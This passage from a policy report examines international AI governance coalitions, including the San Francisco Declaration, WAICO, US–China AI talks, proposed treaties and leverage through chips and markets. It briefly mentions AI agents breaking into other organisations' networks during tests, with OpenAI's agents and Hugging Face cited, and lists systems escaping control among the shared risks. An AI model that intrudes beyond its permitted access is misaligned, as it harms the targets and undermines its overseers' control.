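| India | No | Neither |
| Israel | Yes | Neither |
| Japan | Yes | Paris Call |
| Qatar | No | Neither |
| Singapore | Yes | Call for Control |
| South Korea | Yes | Neither |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Call for Control |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Paris Call |

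By a rough calculation at 2025 exchange rates, these ten countries produce about 41% of the world's output, far more than the signatories of either autumn statement. The San Francisco group also includes the United States, where the leading frontier developers are based. Among AI groups, it comes closest to being an economically powerful coalition of ten, but its members joined for a different purpose.

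Under the declaration, the signatories will work together to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how that a hostile state could steal or acquire. They will also protect infrastructure that AI supply chains need, such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They proposed five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in industry, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration does not itself create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

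None of this limits the risks a model may pose. Suppose a company in one of the ten countries trains a model that could help someone design a virus. The signatories have agreed to help stop a hostile state from stealing it, but the company could still release it to the public. Preventing theft does improve safety somewhat, since thieves could remove a model's safeguards. But the partnership is generally moving away from restrictions. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity that favours growth, and American officials contrasted this approach with restrictive regulation, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

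Pax Silica may eventually give its members a material benefit. The State Department plans a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments of chips and minerals and speed trusted cargo through customs. If the trial works, other members could adopt it. The department has offered up to $50 million for the project, and in March it announced plans to put $250 million into a wider fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that fund Congress had approved or the department had spent.

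Bean reports criticism that the partnership is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is well placed. Experts at the July meeting organised by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies asked what the partnership, which had no public plan, offered its members. They said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. If so, these countries joined partly because they feared being cut off. That is a stronger motive than agreement on policy, but it gives them little influence over what the partnership does.

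The declaration does not name China, but China's government took it as an attempt to exclude the country. The next day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026). The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily made a similar complaint in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) and predicted that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation.

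### China's open door

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The UN took longer to start its dialogue on AI, although China was gathering only willing governments. The organisation will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

WAICO's stated purpose is to give more countries access to AI, help them build their own skills and systems, and narrow what Chinese officials call the global intelligence gap. Under the proposed design, any sovereign state could join, whatever its political system. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared this design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. The researchers, at universities in China and Brazil, scored each founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 on how strongly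 it stressed each of several principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. A text that scored 1 on each of the first three and 0.5 on each of the other two would get 3 − 1 = 2.

| Body or agreement | Who can join | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Any state | +2.0 |
| African Union AI strategy | African states | +1.5 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0 |
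| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | States with shared values | −1.5 |

Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it were open to any state, had a strongly positive score and did not test a country's values. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics also had open membership and a positive score, but Guey and colleagues set it apart because it is based on human rights. An obvious weakness of the index is that it combines rights with safety, so the score would not show whether a government cared a great deal about dangerous models but very little about free speech. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance does include safety and controllability among its principles.

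Guey and colleagues also found that none of the eight Western-led bodies and agreements they examined gave full weight to closing the gap between rich and poor countries. This helps explain China's appeal. Building AI capacity was governments' first priority in the UN's consultation, and China offers an organisation devoted to it. Chinese companies also release many models that anyone can download and adapt. Experts at the July meeting thought these releases had done more than Chinese diplomacy to build other countries' capacity. They also noted that some firms were turning to Chinese models when American ones were too expensive or unavailable. American limits on access to frontier models are therefore likely to help China recruit other countries.

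But few of the 29 signatories were African and none were Western, according to participants in that meeting. This is a poor start for a group that wants to speak for countries left behind by AI. Some of the experts thought the launch was mostly for show, with no clear commitments. In June, before the founding agreement, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement may have filled some of these gaps. But until the organisation spends money or adopts rules, its openness mainly shows that governments will join a group with few obligations.

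### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under Donald Trump, officials have described several wider understandings, but very little is in writing.

| Date in 2026 | Reported agreement or plan | Who reported it |
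|---|---|---|
| May | A protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to CNBC |
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | The US government, after a summit |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump, without details |
| November | AI should be "always under human control" | China, in its account of the talks |
| November | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent |

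Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the September dialogue. Trump rejected international AI governance at the UN that month, but his administration evidently makes an exception for talks with China.

An incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from the United States and might retaliate. A prompt explanation from Washington could stop them if they believed it. But the channel would not require either country to prevent such accidents, and its value would depend on how soon a company told its own government.

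Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Trump's phrase and China's, which are compatible but too general to test. Bessent's claim about military decisions is much more specific, and would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so it is best treated as one side's account of a conversation. The Chinese phrase could cover the same point, or it could mean only that people should be able to switch AI systems off.

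US and Chinese AI rules may be growing more alike. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that policymakers in both countries worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. A Chinese standards framework and a draft American law would both give special treatment to models trained with around 10²⁶ calculations or more. Some developers in both countries also have their models tested before release.

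The American and Chinese measures are less alike than they look. The American law is only a draft. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but the order rules out compulsory licensing. One of the Chinese examples is a laboratory's own policy. Shared thresholds would make an agreement easier to write, but either government might still refuse to let the other check its developers.

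### Rival groups, two states or a broker

Several experts at the July meeting warned that Pax Silica and WAICO could make a common agreement harder by forcing countries to choose a side. No Western country has joined WAICO, and Amodei's proposed coalition would exclude China by design. China's angry response to the San Francisco Declaration suggests that even a supply-chain agreement can add to distrust.

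So far the division has not stopped the two governments from talking. The United States announced the dialogue three months after the Pax Silica summit, and Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen four days after the San Francisco signing. The groups' subjects also don't require countries to choose between them, because a government can buy minerals from an American ally and take part in Chinese training programmes. Guey and colleagues cite Cihon and others (2020), who found that competing forums have drawbacks but also let governments experiment. The division would be more dangerous if the groups started writing incompatible safety standards, and some of the experts thought the two powers might split over standards for AI agents.

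Others think that the United States and China must reach an agreement first. One reason is that they have most of the computing power. Another is that Barrett's model, which gives discouraging results for ten countries, gives better ones for two. If only two identical countries mattered, each would make one unit of effort alone and two units in a coalition. Cooperation would give each a payoff of 2 instead of 1.5. If either country left, the other would also cut its effort back to one unit. Both payoffs would then return to 1.5, so neither country gains by leaving and the agreement is self-enforcing.

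Frontier AI fits this example only in part. In the model, each country can see what the other is doing, but a secret training run is harder to detect than a coal power station. The model also assumes that neither country cares about being ahead. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers, so it may see a common limit as giving up its lead, while China may see it as making that lead permanent.

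Putting the US and China first makes most sense for rules that would slow their best developers, since neither government is likely to hold its companies back while the other's continue. It makes less sense for testing methods, incident reports and laws about models sold in a particular market. The G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code and the EU passed its AI law without an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The experts who met in July suggested the two governments could begin with specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models or reporting on risks to the financial system.

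Middle powers might help the United States and China reach such an agreement. Britain persuaded both governments to sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and India did the same in New Delhi in 2026, though neither text limited what developers could do. Five of the nine US partners in San Francisco had also signed one of the autumn statements on frontier AI, so governments can join a US-led group and still ask for stronger safety rules. Bessent, who took part in the talks with China, also attended France's meeting in Paris.

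None of this shows that a middle power has changed either superpower's policy. The September dialogue followed a summit between the two governments, and no other country is known to have brokered it. Countries anxious to keep their access to American models are in a weak position to press Washington for limits. The Global Public Policy Institute's warning about Carney's plan applies here too, since both superpowers can offer favours to individual countries. Middle powers may have more success with the technical work. American and Chinese officials need to agree on what counts as an AI incident for their new channel to work, and they could start from the OECD's classification, which the G7 is already encouraging governments to use.

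## Could an AI coalition bring outsiders along?

No AI coalition formed by December 2026 penalizes governments that stay out. Researchers have designed several that would, mostly by denying outsiders AI chips or access to members' markets. Such a coalition could put real pressure on most countries, but its influence over the United States is much more doubtful because its members depend on American models.

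### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states. Each government would license its own AI developers, and the organization would check whether the government's laws met a common standard and whether the government could enforce them, much as FATF assesses countries' controls against money laundering. The organization would not normally inspect developers itself.

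This division of work is meant to protect secrets, because an international inspector who examined a frontier developer closely enough to judge a model's safety might also learn how to build one. Poorer states could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, but would still impose any penalties themselves.

Trager and colleagues suggested that governments require a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, for the company training it, and for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

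Members would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling chips to those states. Suppose a country loses its certificate because its regulator approved a dangerous model without testing it. A company there could no longer sell accounting software built on that model to customers in member states. A carmaker that had used the model to design its cars might lose its exports to member states too, because the rule covers any AI involved in developing a product.

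In the stronger version of the plan, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments usually have to agree to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to others. Under this plan, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to agree to withhold it. That is a good answer to doubts about whether a club would carry out its threats, but it also carries a risk. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, it could set off a cascade in which the remaining members weakened or abandoned the agreement.

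They recommended that governments consider starting with a small group while broader talks continued, partly because the small group's existence might push the others towards a deal. But they expected a closed club to have less legitimacy and win less compliance from other states. They also cited a large group that moved quickly. In late 1944, 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in about a month, although Germany and Japan were not invited and the Soviet Union stayed away.

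The plan is more likely to comply with trade law than Nordhaus's uniform tariff, because WTO rules allow restrictions necessary for safety or essential security. Trager and colleagues think the plan's restrictions would probably qualify if they worked and followed an internationally agreed standard. A standard written by ten governments might not count as internationally agreed.

The plan would face a greater problem if the United States did not join, because members would have to ban products made with American models, including tools their own companies use every day. The United States could retaliate by withholding models and chips, or by making threats like those that won it an exemption from the minimum tax. The plan would work far better with the United States as a founder. Trager and colleagues suggested reserving seats on the organization's board for the most advanced AI states.

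### A treaty that could stop a training run

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty, under which developers could keep building larger models unless tests revealed an unacceptable risk. AI safety institutes would set a threshold of computing power and test each model above it during training, with access to its inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure the company paused.

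Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and governments would track chip sales and might allow international inspections.

Under the treaty, companies could no longer decide for themselves whether to pause, as they could under the Paris Call. But the treaty relies on tests that are not yet good enough. Britain's institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. There is also little agreement on the threshold for regulating a model. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, it ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

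Choosing an inspector is also difficult. Institutes may be able to carry out the most intrusive tests only on models built in their own country, so other governments would have to trust the results. For American models, they would have to trust the American institute's successor, which must also guard against foreign regulation.

Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. They think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives for joining, but their list of provisions contains no penalty for staying out. Members might not face much of a penalty for breaking the agreement either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement in which great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. It also mentions proposals for a much stronger arrangement in which members hold keys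 to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes harsher treatment of outsiders. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict its own frontier research and deny other states advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It would respond to open violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Few countries could resist both superpowers, but the plan assumes that the two will agree, and other coalitions are struggling to bring about that agreement.

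A more recent plan lets middle powers begin without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. They would restrict AI trade with outsiders, then move in agreed steps to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation if an outsider continued dangerous research. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. Unlike the countries defending the minimum tax, the members would agree to act at the same time, so that a superpower could not easily punish them one by one.

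The 24 countries that signed either of the autumn statements have about 25% of world output but, by a rough count, only 9% of the world's people. Adding India would take them past both thresholds. A large enough coalition is therefore conceivable, but these governments would be threatening to embargo their main supplier of AI, which is also a military ally of many of them.

| Proposal | Who inspects | What triggers action | What an outsider loses | How it could retaliate |
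|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | National regulators, checked by an international body | A state fails to obtain or keep its certificate | Sales of AI-based products, possibly chips | Withhold models or chips, impose tariffs |
| Conditional treaty | AI safety institutes and private auditors | An institute finds an unacceptable risk | Nothing specified | It would have no need to |
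| US-Chinese coalition | The coalition | Forbidden AI development | Chips and chipmaking equipment, then other trade | Few options if both superpowers are members |
| Middle-power agreement | A shared verification system | An outsider crosses a limit set in advance | AI trade, then potentially all trade | Cut off models, cloud services and military support |

The last column is a judgement about what outsiders could do, not part of the proposals.

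### When one absent state undoes the gain

Cuts in carbon emissions add up. If ten countries each emit 100 million tonnes a year and seven of them halve their emissions, the total falls by 350 million tonnes, from 1,000 million to 650 million. That is 70% of the reduction if all ten had halved their emissions. The three outsiders offset the members' cuts only to the extent that production moves to them.

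Some AI risks are what economists call weakest-link problems, because they depend on the least careful developer. Suppose ten countries each have a company whose model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Nine keep their models private until they have reliable safeguards, but the tenth lets anyone download its model. A terrorist needs only one model, so the caution of the nine achieves almost nothing.

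Accidents follow a different pattern. Suppose each careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year, each careful one has a 1% chance, and the accidents are independent.

| Careful developers | Chance of at least one accident in the year |
|---|---|
| None of ten | 65% |
| Seven of ten | 32% |
| Nine of ten | 18% |
| All ten | 10% |

If nine of the ten developers are careful, the world gets about 85% of the possible reduction in risk. One absent state can therefore defeat an effort to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists, but not necessarily an effort to prevent accidents. But the example treats all developers alike. An absent state with the strongest models and the most training runs would account for far more than a tenth of the danger.

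Competition could make the result worse, because outsiders may take larger risks while members pause. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. In that model, the danger is especially high when rivals are closely matched.

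Partial membership works much better for sharing information. If 60 of a year's 100 serious incidents involve developers in member states, members can learn from those 60 whatever outsiders do. Tests are even easier to share, because once one group has written a good test for dangerous biological knowledge, any government can use it. Sharing incident reports and tests doesn't restrain a reckless outsider, but it helps members find problems in the models they use, wherever those models come from.

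Governments could do much of this without the United States or China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined laws, guidance and bills in 19 countries and the EU, none of which they count as hosting a frontier developer. As of July 2026, only EU law required companies that provide AI models to report serious incidents. None of the 20 jurisdictions had a body to combine reports from different developers and look for a common cause.

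Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates had no duty to report such incidents. Two months later, all three signed the Call for Control, which includes a request that governments share such reports. They could begin by requiring companies to report these incidents.

### Which parts of the EU's law spread

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two main sets of rules that other governments might copy. One covers high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire. The other covers general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for the most powerful, which the EU presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A coalition on frontier AI would mostly want other governments to copy the second set.

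Schwab and colleagues found that governments outside South Korea had taken up the EU's high-risk category, but none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. The duties these governments impose therefore fall largely on organisations that use AI, such as banks and public agencies, rather than on the developers that decide how capable and how safe a model is.

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the study whose own law places binding duties on these developers. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training calculations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be among the most advanced and pose a sufficiently severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would be in the EU's strictest class but outside South Korea's. The Korean threshold matches those in President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's law, which suggests, but does not prove, American influence.

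*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) credits the AI Act with international influence similar to that of the EU's data protection law. It also reports objections that copied rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. So far, few governments outside Europe have turned ambitious drafts into law. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would make providers assess their models' risks, but none had passed by July 2026. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding rules on general-purpose AI in force.

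The EU has since delayed the part of its law that others found easiest to copy. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of those duties had been due to start in August 2026. Governments still debating similar bills could now copy the delay too, though it is too early to tell whether they will.

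A law can also spread through companies, even if no other government copies it. After the EU tightened its data protection rules, many companies rebuilt their systems once and used them everywhere. AI companies may not need to do this, because, as some legal scholars cited by Schwab and colleagues point out, a developer can sell the same model worldwide and write extra risk assessments only for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for developers apply to the model itself, so changing it for each market would be expensive. If they are right, customers elsewhere would get the safer model too.

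There is little evidence yet on which view is right. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only faint traces of the AI Act in developers' privacy documents, and Mistral, a French company, was the only developer to mention it explicitly. But a developer could have changed how it tests for biological risks without mentioning this in a privacy policy.

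### From California to New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

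New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law. When she signed it that December, she said that it built on California's framework. There is therefore documented evidence that New York borrowed from California for the final wording of its law, but not for the original idea.

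The evidence is weaker for Illinois. Its law came later and resembles the other two, but legislators in all three states were dealing with the same companies and the same lack of a federal law, so Illinois might have acted without California's example.

The later laws are stricter than California's in some ways, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those states were free riding. Once companies have prepared for one state's rules, similar rules elsewhere cost them less, and legislators face less resistance. But these states have an advantage that foreign governments lack, since the leading developers are based in California. The sequence is better evidence that American states can influence each other than that a foreign coalition could influence Washington.

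### What members could withhold, and what they could lose

A coalition's most obvious leverage is access to its market. A developer that earns $100 billion a year, $20 billion of it in member states, would probably accept a required safety test that cost it $2 billion in delays. If members instead demanded a long pause that would cost it $40 billion, it would do better to leave their markets. Market access can therefore support moderate rules on testing and reporting, but probably not a long halt to development.

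If the developer leaves, members lose its models. The US government can also cut them off without meaning to pressure them, as it did in June when, for domestic reasons, it made Anthropic block foreign access to its newest models. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, calls the harm to allies collateral damage, which officials had not seriously considered. Chatham House advises countries that rely on a superpower's AI to seek written guarantees of access, keep enough expertise to evaluate foreign systems, and prepare ways to end their reliance. These precautions would also make a coalition's threats more believable, since its members could better withstand retaliation.

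Chips offer more concentrated leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the states with export controls could use their control over the chip supply to discourage unsafe development. Two of the Paris Call's signatories are important to that supply. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. But American companies design most AI chips, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so the Dutch and Japanese governments could put much more pressure on China or a smaller outsider than on the United States.

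Withholding chips also delays outsiders' AI development more than it prevents it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in two years. An outsider with a tenth of the computing power it wanted would fall roughly a year behind, if it could learn the improved methods.

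Outsiders may also see the controls as an attempt to preserve the members' lead. Hatz recalls the American plan of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to secure American dominance. She also describes the "Chips for Peace" plan, under which participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits, and restrict outsiders' access to chips. Sharing the benefits would give outsiders a better reason to join, as the ozone fund did for China and India.

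A coalition could require cloud companies to refuse to train models for unlicensed developers, but the largest cloud companies are American. A coalition without the United States could impose that rule only on data centres in its own territory and on its own companies abroad.

Governments have more control over what they buy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others make binding commitments to open public contracts to each other's suppliers, mainly to reduce their dependence on the superpowers. The same contracts could require independent safety tests. There is some evidence that this kind of pressure works. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat ministry guidance as an order even when it has no legal force, partly because they want government contracts.

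The Atlantic Council judged in early 2026 that favouring local suppliers over American ones was still more a risk than a reality. Requiring every supplier to take the same tests would be easier to defend to Washington, but ministries would have to accept worse models if the companies with the best ones refused.

Insurance is more speculative. An insurer could refuse to cover a hospital that used an untested model, but the hospital would care only if it could be held liable for the model's mistakes. The G7 and its partners used insurance against Russia in December 2022, when they stopped their insurers from covering tankers carrying Russian oil sold above $60 a barrel. Russia then assembled a fleet that did without those insurers. Ball instead proposes rewarding developers that accept private oversight by protecting them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. A coalition could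 offer foreign developers the same protection without asking their governments to join.

Open-weight models weaken threats to cut off access to AI. Members that lost access to American models could use Chinese open-weight ones instead, and so could an outsider that the coalition had cut off. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

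Those months could still be useful. If a new closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, members have about half a year to repair the software before an open-weight model can find the same flaws. Members cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.
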